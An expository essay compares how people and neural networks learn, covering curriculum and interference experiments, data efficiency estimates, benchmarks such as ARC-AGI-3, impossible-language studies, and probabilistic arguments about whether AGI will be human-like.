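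People who had practised one garden at a time did better on the mixed test. Standard networks did worse when trained this way, and forgot the first garden while learning the second. They forgot less if they had first learned to represent unlabelled pictures of trees. Some of the difference between people and networks may therefore come from the adults' lifelong experience of seeing trees.

*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* found a similar reversal with stories. People read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next, which depended on the story's setting. They learned better when stories with the same setting came in long blocks, whereas models that stored both settings' patterns in the same connections needed the settings mixed.

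Small changes are enough to make a network behave more like a person here. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023) made two. The signal for the current task lingers into the next trial, so rapid switching blurs it. The network also strengthens connections between units that are active together, so that each task comes to activate its own set of hidden units. The modified network learned two tasks in sequence without forgetting, and did worse when trials of the two were mixed. Its designers were trying to reproduce the human result, so their success shows that gradient descent with these additions could explain that result, but not that the brain works this way.

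People don't always benefit from blocks either. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (2026), the right answer depended on two features in combination, so anyone who practised one part of the task at a time could miss how they fitted together. People and networks both did badly with blocks, and both did better when the examples went from easy to hard. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests why the results differ. People do better with blocks when a short rule describes the task, and better with mixing when no such rule exists. A network can show the same pattern if it can also work out a rule from recent examples without changing its connections. People therefore differ from the simplest networks in this respect, but perhaps not from the kind behind today's language models.

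### When new learning damages old

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested 305 people and paired each with a "twin", a network that received the same trials in the same order. The learners had to place six imaginary plants on a circle, once for summer and once for winter. The angle from the summer position to the winter position was the same for all six plants, for example 120° clockwise. The learners then got six new plants, for which the angle was either unchanged or differed by 30° or 180°. Finally, they went back to the original plants.

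When the new rule was similar to the old one, the new plants were easier to learn, but learning them interfered more with the old knowledge. Networks that learned a rule 30° from the original also applied it to the original plants, while those that learned a rule 180° away returned to the old rule without trouble. The networks used the same patterns of activity for the two similar tasks, so changing one changed the other, but they used separate patterns for the opposite rules. People in the 30° group also misapplied the new rule more often than people in the 180° group. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) likewise found that partly similar tasks interfere with each other in both brains and networks.

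Of the 80 people analysed in the 30° group, 38 used the new rule when they returned to the old plants, and 42 went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters. Lumpers adapted faster to the new plants and were better at working out winter positions they hadn't been told (81% accuracy against 69%). But they were worse at remembering individual summer positions and whether they had first seen a plant early or late in the experiment.

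Networks with weak initial connections behaved like lumpers, and networks with strong initial connections behaved like splitters. Strong random connections already give each plant a distinct pattern, so the network can memorise each one without finding what they share. Varying the strength of the initial connections neatly reproduces individual differences, but nobody knows of anything in the brain that corresponds to it. The networks also needed to go through each participant's trials 100 times in every phase.

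### Memorising answers or finding the rule

A transformer can learn in two ways. One is through training, which changes its connections. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) calls this in-weights learning. The other is in-context learning, in which the transformer picks up a pattern from examples in its input while its connections stay the same.

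Across several experiments, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield tested 530 people and a small transformer on a task that could be solved either by discovering a rule or by memorising which digit went with which picture. Participants saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to pick the digit that went with it. The same picture also appeared in the ring, and the rule was that the right digit was always three steps clockwise from it. To tell which way people had learned, the researchers later showed them new pictures, where only the rule worked, and old pictures without a match in the ring, where only memory worked.

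The researchers varied how often pictures repeated, showing the $k$-th most common picture with a probability proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0$, every picture in the 150 training trials was new. With $\alpha=4$, one picture appeared 139 times. People who saw only new pictures scored 86% on the test of the rule and 7% on the test of memory, where guessing gives about 10%. With $\alpha=4$, people scored 17% on the rule and 97% on memory. The transformers made the same switch at about the same point, near $\alpha=1$. When half the training trials used varied pictures and half used repetitive ones, 34% of people and 62% of transformers learned both the rule and the answers.

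This match is closer than one would expect from how the two systems are built, and not all artificial networks show it. Two older designs trained on the same task never reliably learned the rule. People and transformers also seem to apply the rule in similar ways. When people were shown a blurred ring and could reveal parts of it with a mouse, they first looked for the matching picture and then moved three steps round. The transformer also looks for a match, but it links every picture in the ring to its digit at the same time.

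People who saw the varied pictures first found the rule and could still memorise the common pictures afterwards, but people who started with the repetitive ones often missed the rule. Neither order helped transformers, because what they learned in the second half of training overwrote what they had learned in the first.

The transformers also got much more training. Each trained on 640,000 examples (5,000 batches of 128), over 4,000 times as many as the 150 that people got. But a ratio like this mostly reflects what the learners already knew. The participants had spent decades with pictures, digits and clocks, and they knew from the instructions that there was a rule, while the transformers started with random connections. A fairer comparison has to include a person's experience from birth.

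### A child's words and a model's

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the estimate behind BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on that much text or less. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. An English token is about three-quarters of a word, so the ratio is

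$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times0.75}{10^{8}}\approx110{,}000.$$

Hearing that many words at the child's rate would take about 1.5 million years. Newer models have used more; in 2025, for example, Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens.

This exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because Llama 3 also learned to program and learned more facts than any 13-year-old knows. The BabyLM competition is a better test of how much text a network needs to learn what a child learns. The best entries trained on 100 million words choose the grammatical sentence from a pair such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim" about 85% of the time, while people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. On some tests, winners of the 2023 round beat models trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

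But early winners went through their text hundreds of times, and so processed tens of billions of words. Children also hear the same phrases often, and brains replay memories, but probably not on that scale. The 2025 round allowed at most ten passes, and its best entries mostly relied on new training objectives and architectures. Grammar is also easier for these models to learn than basic knowledge of the physical and social world. On questions that need such knowledge, entries in the 2024 round did only a little better than guessing, though a five-year-old would find many of the questions easy.

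A child learns such things mainly by looking and doing, so researchers have also trained networks on video from cameras that infants wore on their heads. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and others trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child between the ages of six months and two years, along with about 37,500 things that people said to the child. The network learned to match words to what was in view. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 67%.

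This result is impressive because the 61 hours were only about 1% of the child's waking life. But the test pictures came from the same child's video. With ordinary pictures of objects on a white background, the network was right only about 35% of the time, whereas a two-year-old has little trouble recognising a ball in a picture book. Networks since trained on larger collections of such video improve with more hours but still do worse than networks trained on curated images.

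Newborn chicks allow a better-controlled comparison because experimenters can decide everything the chicks see. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood compared chicks raised seeing a single object with vision transformers trained on simulated views from the same chambers. The transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. At least in this narrow task, the networks didn't need more data than the chicks. Humans have an advantage mainly in tasks that require combining many kinds of knowledge and using them in unfamiliar situations.

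### Do people really have less data?

Yann LeCun argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, the child has received more than 100 trillion bytes of visual data, at least as much as all the text Llama 3 was trained on.

Gwern replies that the raw number of bytes is meaningless because most of what we see is predictable, and that an image usually contains no more information than a few hundred or a thousand tokens. If we correct LeCun's estimate by assuming that a child takes in three new images every second, each worth 500 tokens, the total by the age of four is about 86 billion tokens. That is still only about 1/170 of what Llama 3 was trained on, and the estimate is generous, since successive images of the same scene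 add little new information. Vision may account for much of the 110,000-fold gap, but not all of it.

Most blind children learn to speak well without any of this visual data, which also counts against LeCun's argument. Giving networks pictures as well as text hasn't helped as much as his argument suggests it should. In BabyLM's 2024 round, none of the entries trained on both beat the organisers' baseline.

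Children also choose what to learn from, which can in principle greatly reduce the data they need. Suppose a learner wants to find the point on a scale of a million positions where the answer changes from "no" to "yes". It needs only 20 questions if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, but it would need something like a million randomly picked examples to find the exact point. Gwern doubts that children experiment this carefully, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. That is a fair point about toddlers, but a few well-timed questions to a parent could still teach a child as much as thousands of random sentences.

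### Evolved priors or a better algorithm?

Evolution may have given people useful expectations about the world, so that they need less experience to learn about it. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and others tested how much people's expectations matter in a simple video game with ladders, keys and spikes. People usually finished it in about two minutes. When the researchers changed the graphics so that nothing looked like what it was, people took about twenty minutes. A learning program with no prior knowledge of things like ladders did about equally well on most versions of the game. People's speed therefore came largely from what they already knew, but the players were adults, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of this knowledge was innate.

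Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks evolved expectations can't be the whole explanation. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said models generalise dramatically worse than people. He accepts that evolution could explain why people are good at seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are recent, and people learn those efficiently and reliably too. He infers that people probably have a better learning algorithm, and that machines could have one as well.

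If Sutskever is right, human learning is unusual compared with today's AI systems, but may not be compared with future ones. But his argument assumes that evolution could help people learn mathematics only by preparing them for mathematics specifically. A general expectation that the world contains separate objects, causes and a few simple rules would help with both hunting and algebra. People also invented mathematics and programming and spent centuries improving the textbooks, so these subjects are unusually well suited to human learners. And someone who starts to program at 16 has already been talking and counting for years.

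There is also little direct evidence that people have a better learning algorithm than networks do. Gwern points out that researchers have been proposing biologically plausible learning rules since 1949 and that none has outperformed backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer backpropagation, suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 might have a much better learning algorithm than people do, because it knows far more than any person even though the brain has many more connections. Whether people or networks look more efficient depends on whether we count experience or connections.

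### Gwern's proposal

Gwern suggests that people and networks differ mainly in how they balance size and data. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, several hundred times as many connections as GPT-3. The largest Llama 3 model was trained on about 37 tokens for each of its 405 billion parameters. Even with the generous estimate of 86 billion visual tokens, a four-year-old has received less than one token for every thousand synapses. Gwern proposes that brains learn well from little data because they are far larger than the data seem to require, and because they change their connections in very large steps.

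Large steps can affect which solution a network finds. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\lambda$ measures how sharply the valley curves. With $\eta=0.3$ and a sharp valley with $\lambda=10$, the multiplier is −2, so each step lands the network on the other side of the bottom, twice as far away, and it eventually leaves the valley. In a flatter valley with $\lambda=2$, the multiplier is 0.4, so the network settles. Researchers call the jump out of a sharp valley a catapult. Solutions in flat valleys often, but not always, generalise better.

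A network trained like this would do badly for most of its training and remember few details, but end up with a robust general understanding. Gwern thinks this would explain why people have such long childhoods and forget nearly all their early years, and why they are much harder than networks to fool with slightly altered images. One could test the idea by training a model with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, at a high learning rate that rises and falls, and then trying it on arithmetic and on images designed to fool networks. Gwern rates the proposal as "unlikely" to be right.

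Size alone wouldn't be enough if the usual scaling laws hold. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained over 400 language models and fitted the formula

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $L$ is the model's error at predicting text, $N$ its number of parameters and $D$ its number of training tokens. For the roughly 130 million tokens that a 13-year-old has heard, the last term is 2.2, and no increase in $N$ can reduce it. Even an infinitely large network would have an error of about 3.9. The formula gives the same error to a network with only 5 million parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens. This extrapolates well beyond the models that DeepMind trained, and assumes that a network sees each token once. Still, Gwern needs the new way of training to change the formula, not just to move along it.

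In 2025, Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and others at Stanford found that changes to training can do this to some extent. They trained networks on only 200 million tokens, not much more than a child hears. They used many passes over the data, larger networks and much stronger regularisation, which keeps the connections weak and discourages memorising, and they combined the predictions of several networks. Their best recipe learned as much as a standard one would from about five times the data. This is an improvement in the direction Gwern predicted, though it used strong regularisation rather than catapults, and a factor of five is far smaller than 110,000 or even 170.

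If the proposal is roughly right, people learn by ordinary methods with extreme settings, and engineers could copy those settings when data become scarcer than computing power. So far, engineers have mostly had the easier option of using more text.

### Learning a new game

So far we have counted experience from the start of training. People also learn quickly when they meet something new, and AI systems have improved most at this in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games from ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded. The games have no instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them.

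The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, not just on how many games it wins. Under the formula ARC Prize published at the launch in March 2026, a system's score on a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to its own, up to a limit. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. An overall score of 63% could mean that a system solves every level with about 26% more actions than people need, or that it plays as well as people on most levels and fails the rest. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

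The best score at the launch was about 0.5%. ARC Prize reported 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and in September it reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize treats that score as the one to use when comparing models. It scored 99.9% on a harness that lets it use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the record of the game that the model can consult. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with the right support, and the gap suggests that many of its failures on the standard harness came from handling that record badly rather than from being unable to work out the games. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming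 that Astra is AGI.

With its preferred harness, an AI system can learn these games in about as few moves as a person. Quick learning in a new situation therefore isn't unique to people, and gradient descent on huge amounts of data can produce it. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count experience from before the game. A person has a lifetime of it, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read and possibly on many similar games. So the score isn't evidence that a network could learn to learn this quickly from as little experience as a child gets.

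A model can need far more training data than a person and still learn new tasks quickly afterwards. Language models need 100,000 times as many words as a child, and in March 2026 they were slow at learning new games, but within six months they no longer were. A prediction based only on the word count might have missed this improvement. People are a poor guide to how much data it takes to build an AGI, but a better guide to how quickly it could learn a new task once built.

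## Do language models resemble people because of how they learn or what they learn from?

Most of the networks that psychologists have compared with people learned only from the experiment itself, but companies train language models to predict an enormous amount of text that people wrote. A model may therefore behave like a person because it is copying people, rather than because it learns as they do. Human-like behaviour in a language model is evidence about its learning algorithm only if copying can't explain it.

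### Cannell's prediction

Cannell says he predicted well in advance that language models would share people's biases and limitations. Engineers can train one network to imitate others by using the other networks' inputs and outputs, a method called distillation. The internet contains a vast number of outputs from human brains, so Cannell thinks that training on it partly distils human minds. As evidence, he wrote in 2023 that language models could write poems and code but had trouble multiplying, and that flattery worked on them. He concluded that the size of the space of possible minds doesn't matter, because training on human data leads to the human part of it.

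One commenter on the post replied that a model can copy human errors without the thinking that produced them. Human thoughts help cause the text on the internet, so modelling those thoughts is one way to predict the text, but not the only way. Another commenter compared language models to a realistic painted statue, and pointed to odd strings of characters that made GPT models respond in ways no person would.

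If distillation makes models human-like, as Cannell argues, any algorithm that distills well enough should have the same effect. The models' human-like biases therefore support his view that AI will resemble people, but are weak evidence for his view that brains and AI systems learn in much the same way. Some of the biases also turned out to be temporary. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and others reported that larger GPT-3 models more often gave the tempting wrong answer to trick questions that catch most people, but that ChatGPT mostly answered correctly.

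Errors that the training text doesn't contain would be better evidence. A third reader gave a possible example, in which a version of GPT-3 had to continue a Python programming session that set *a* to 3 and *b* to 5, then swapped them. The model correctly gave *a* times *b* as 15, but gave *a* divided by *b* as 1.0 instead of about 1.67. Python doesn't make this mistake, so the model probably didn't copy it. The reader thought an inattentive person might make a similar mistake, but many kinds of system could lose track of two variables.

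Pope thinks that shared data will make AI even more human-like than similar learning processes would. Most of the data that could soon train a powerful AI is human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If human text produces some trait under almost any algorithm, a forecaster can predict that trait without knowing which algorithm engineers will use. But for the same reason, a researcher who sees the trait learns little about the algorithm. The prediction holds only while engineers keep relying on human text.

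### Impossible languages

One way to separate the two causes is to train a model on a language that people supposedly can't learn. Linguists have found that grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases, not on counting words. No known language, for example, marks a verb as plural by adding a syllable exactly four words later. In 2023 Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that language models can't distinguish such impossible languages from possible ones. If this is right, the models lack an inductive bias that people have.

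Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by altering the English text that BabyLM provides. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in others they reversed them or moved a marker on the verb to four words later. They trained GPT-2 from scratch five times on each version and measured its perplexity on new sentences,

$$2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})}$$

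where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a reversible rule rearranges sentences, each new sentence is exactly as probable as its original, so a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both languages. Any difference must come from the learner and how much it has learned so far. Random shuffling, however, adds information that nobody can predict. Ten different words have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling them can raise even a perfect predictor's total loss by up to $\log_2 10!\approx 21.8$ bits, or about 2.2 bits per word. A model's difficulty with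 random shuffles therefore isn't evidence of a human-like bias.

GPT-2 did worse on every altered language than on the matching version of English, including those with reversible rules. It did much worse on shuffled sentences but only very slightly worse on the counting rules, though it was clearly better at predicting the verb marker when the marker came straight after the verb. Kallini and colleagues attribute the results to information locality, the tendency for words that help to predict each other to be close together. GPT-2 did only slightly worse on reversed English, which keeps neighbouring words together. People may also prefer languages with information locality because they have to process speech as it arrives.

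This is good evidence for a shared bias, since the model never saw normal English and so couldn't have copied a preference for it. But the result has been hard to reproduce. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the method to other languages and found some human-like biases, "though not full alignment". In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The natural language was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It was easier in eight of the nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two when it reversed the whole sentence.

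Ziv and colleagues counted tiny differences the same as large ones, and many of their learning curves nearly coincided. They also divided text into tokens differently, used Wikipedia, and left out the gradual increase in learning rate that Kallini's team used at the start of training. They admit that such choices could change the results, but say that a real bias shouldn't be so sensitive to them.

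The results for reversed English show that this complaint is reasonable. Reversed English was slightly harder to learn than normal English in Kallini's experiment, but easier in Ziv's. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's final error was 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on normal text, though with only one training run for each. All three experiments used small GPT-2 models, so the architecture alone doesn't determine what such a network learns easily.

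Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on the matching version of English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
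| Reversible shuffle | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which lets them master impossible languages. But size can't be the main explanation, because the smallest Qwen model had much smaller gaps than a Llama model with six times as many parameters. The Llama and Qwen models had also trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text beforehand. Someone who reads English fluently can learn to read it backwards, but that doesn't show they could have learned backwards English as a first language. To find out whether size changes the bias, researchers would have to train large models on altered text from the start.

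The evidence about people is even weaker. Bowers and Mitchell argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that a model that easily learns even some impossible languages can't be an adequate model of how people learn. Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that people might also learn some of these languages easily. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out that a well-known study supporting the opposite conclusion examined only one person. The participants in both studies already had a first language, and raising a child on an impossible one would be unethical.

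The experiments give some evidence that people and GPT-2 both learn more easily from words that are close together. They don't show that the two share any bias specific to grammar, and they can't show how different the two are until someone establishes what people can't learn.

### Errors from predicting the next word

Learning from human text doesn't guarantee human errors either. In 2023 Tom McCoy and others at Princeton reasoned that a system that learned by predicting the next word would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

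"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-4 on a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It was also much better at undoing a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than a shift of two, which most people would find easier to count.

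People also let expectations affect what they read, which is why proofreading is hard. But someone who understands how to undo one shift can undo the others. GPT-4's training task and how often things appear in its data therefore explain its errors better than imitation of human mistakes does. Someone who expected a language model to be human-like because its data were human would not have predicted these errors.

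### Centaur

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and others described in *Nature* in July 2025, imitates human decisions more closely than any other model so far. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

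Critics argue that good predictions don't make Centaur a model of the human mind. Bowers and others reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to always give the same answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, so it was probably relying on patterns in those choices without taking the task into account.

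When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, its input usually includes their earlier ones, which makes such patterns easier to use. If someone has pressed the left button nine times out of ten, predicting another press requires little knowledge of psychology. This can't explain all of Centaur's success, since the specialised models had the same information. But a system can evidently predict human choices very well without human limits on memory, so Centaur's success is little evidence that it works as people do.

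Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, makes a similar point with a thought experiment about aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have written. He asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their brains to match ours. He also notes that dolphins find prey by echolocation and sharks by sensing electric fields. Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence than Resnik does, because they think language is so hard a problem that it has few solutions. They agree that researchers have to look inside the models to find out how similar the mechanisms are, but reply that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could examine.

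### Learning without human data

If a system has never seen human data, any resemblance to people can't come from imitating them. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, received only the rules of chess, Go or shogi and learned by playing against itself. It beat the best programs in all three games.

DeepMind had already compared the two ways of learning with AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go. A network that learned from human games was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught version became the stronger player within a day. It rediscovered many of people's standard corner sequences, then played some variations that people hadn't known more often. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn about almost at once.

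AlphaZero's chess resembles human chess in some ways too. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and others found that its network represented many concepts that players use, such as king safety. Lisa Schut and others later extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four grandmasters. All four got better at solving positions that involved those concepts.

The similarities can't come from human data, but they may come from chess itself, since an exposed king is dangerous whoever is playing. Chess is also an unusually easy case because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. The real world gives far less feedback, and an AI that learned about it without human data might find fewer of our concepts useful.

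### From imitation to reinforcement

After training a model on text, companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding the model for solving mathematics problems. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model solves them the way a person would, so imitation should matter less as this part of training grows.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with R1-Zero. The company took a model that had learned to predict text and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without showing it any human examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 16% to 71%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. For the version meant for users, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems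 for deception, later found that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "overshadow" and "vantage" in its reasoning in ways that made little sense to a reader.

Strange wording doesn't show that the reasoning itself has become less human, because reinforcement learning may mostly select among things the model could already do. Yang Yue and others tested this in 2025 by letting models attempt the same problems many times. Models with reinforcement learning did better when they had one attempt, but given enough attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is

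$$1-0.98^{256}\approx 99.4\%.$$

Reinforcement learning could raise the success rate from 2% to 90% just by making the model use that method more often. If reinforcement learning mostly works this way, a model would keep much of what it learned from people, perhaps including human-like motives. But later in 2025, researchers at Nvidia found that longer reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had.

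In 2024, McCoy's team repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained extensively to reason. It did much better than GPT-4, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Reinforcement learning had reduced the effects of learning from text without removing them. All these models are now more than a year old, and companies have since done much more reinforcement learning, so the resemblance to people may have weakened further.

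### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that AI will probably never have a human-like profile of abilities. They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it thinks like us, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. An intelligence can act as we do (outward familiarity) without using the same mechanisms (inward familiarity). Centaur, for example, is outwardly familiar in most of its choices, but its memory for digits suggests it is inwardly strange.

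Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common view that AI climbs a single scale from narrow abilities to human-level intelligence and beyond. Like Shanahan, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in many environments, but they see no neutral way to decide how much each goal and environment should count. A system can therefore be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, with no fact about whether it or people are more intelligent overall.

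They also warn against judging a system by one test. An AI that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be very capable, just as people are intelligent even though optical illusions fool them. Conversely, a high IQ score may accompany broad abilities in people but not in a machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument for expecting AI to be strange is weaker where it relies on the differences between AI's architecture and origin and ours. Like Yudkowsky's map, those differences don't show how different the resulting minds will be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI the strangest intelligence that people have encountered, stranger than an octopus, which at least has a body and needs to find food. But they also count learned habits and cultural practices as sources of familiarity. Language models learn a great deal of human culture and octopuses learn none, so on that measure language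 models are more familiar.

The prediction that an AI's abilities will be uneven is better supported, because it doesn't depend on architecture. Suppose an AI is 20 times as good as a person at one task, five times as good at another and half as good at a third. If it doubles its ability at all three, it will match people at the third task and be 40 times as good at the first. By the time such an AI became an AGI, it would already be far better than people at many tasks. Human abilities would be a reasonable guide to the minimum it could do, but not the maximum.

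## What can be inferred from one known kind of general intelligence?

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. A forecaster who knew nothing about how brains or networks learn could use a standard statistical rule for predicting from one example. But the rule works only if the forecaster decided in advance what to look for and the next example comes from the same source as the first.

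### One success in one trial

In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession says that after $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Let $p$ be the share of general intelligences that are human-like, and count humanity as one trial with one success. Laplace's rule of succession then gives an estimate of 2/3 for $p$.

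Laplace starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human-like case is twice as probable if $p$ is 0.8 as it is if $p$ is 0.4, so seeing one raises the probability of each value in proportion to its size. The new probability density is $2p$, and its average is

$$\int_0^1 p\cdot 2p\,dp=\frac{2}{3}.$$

On this calculation, there is only a 1% chance that fewer than one in ten general intelligences are human-like. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one case, and much of it comes from the uniform prior, which is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. With a prior equivalent to one success and 99 failures, the expected share would start at 1%, and counting humans as another success would raise it only to 2/101, or about 2%.

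### Deciding what counts as human-like

A more basic problem is that we defined "human-like" after seeing people. If octopuses had been the first animals to wonder about AGI, they would have asked what share of minds are octopus-like, and would also have counted one success in one trial. If the trial would have succeeded whatever evolution produced, success has probability 1 for every value of $p$, so it gives no information about $p$ and the forecaster should keep their prior.

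We could try to correct for this by listing all the kinds of design in advance and treating them alike. With $k$ kinds, the rule becomes

$$\frac{s+1}{n+k}$$

for the kind that turned up. With two kinds the answer is still 2/3, but with ten it is 18%, and with a thousand it is 0.2%. The answer now depends on how finely we divide up the designs, which is the problem of choosing a measure in another form.

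It would be better to choose a trait for reasons unrelated to people, before checking whether people have it. Temporal-difference learning comes fairly close to this, since its formula existed before anyone recorded the dopamine signals that match it. The test wasn't completely fair, though, because the formula drew on theories of how animals learn.

### When engineers do the choosing

Evolution produced people, but engineers will produce the first AGI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that engineers in effect draw from the same distribution of designs as evolution, perhaps because few designs work. Suppose that otherwise they hit on a human-like design only 10% of the time. Even if we accept Laplace's 2/3 for evolution, the probability that the first AGI is human-like is then

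$$0.5\times\frac{2}{3}+0.5\times0.1\approx38\%.$$

These numbers are only illustrative, but under these assumptions, finding out how engineers search for designs would help us forecast AGI more than discovering other species that learn as we do. If astronomers found a thousand other evolved species that all learned as we do, the 2/3 would rise to almost 1, but the forecast for AGI would rise only to 55%. If we instead became certain that engineers draw from the same distribution as evolution, the forecast would rise to 67%.

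### Does our existence show that intelligence evolves easily?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, object that this argument overlooks an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or it may take so much luck that only one such planet in $10^{1000}$ produces it. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

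How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in their own room, numbered from 1. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as everyone God created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing the number cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

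If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, SSA provides no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because 100% of them evolved in either scenario. SIA makes easy evolution $10^{1000}$ times as likely as extremely hard evolution, because easy evolution would produce that many times as many observers like us. Even evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to settle a biological question with almost no biological evidence.

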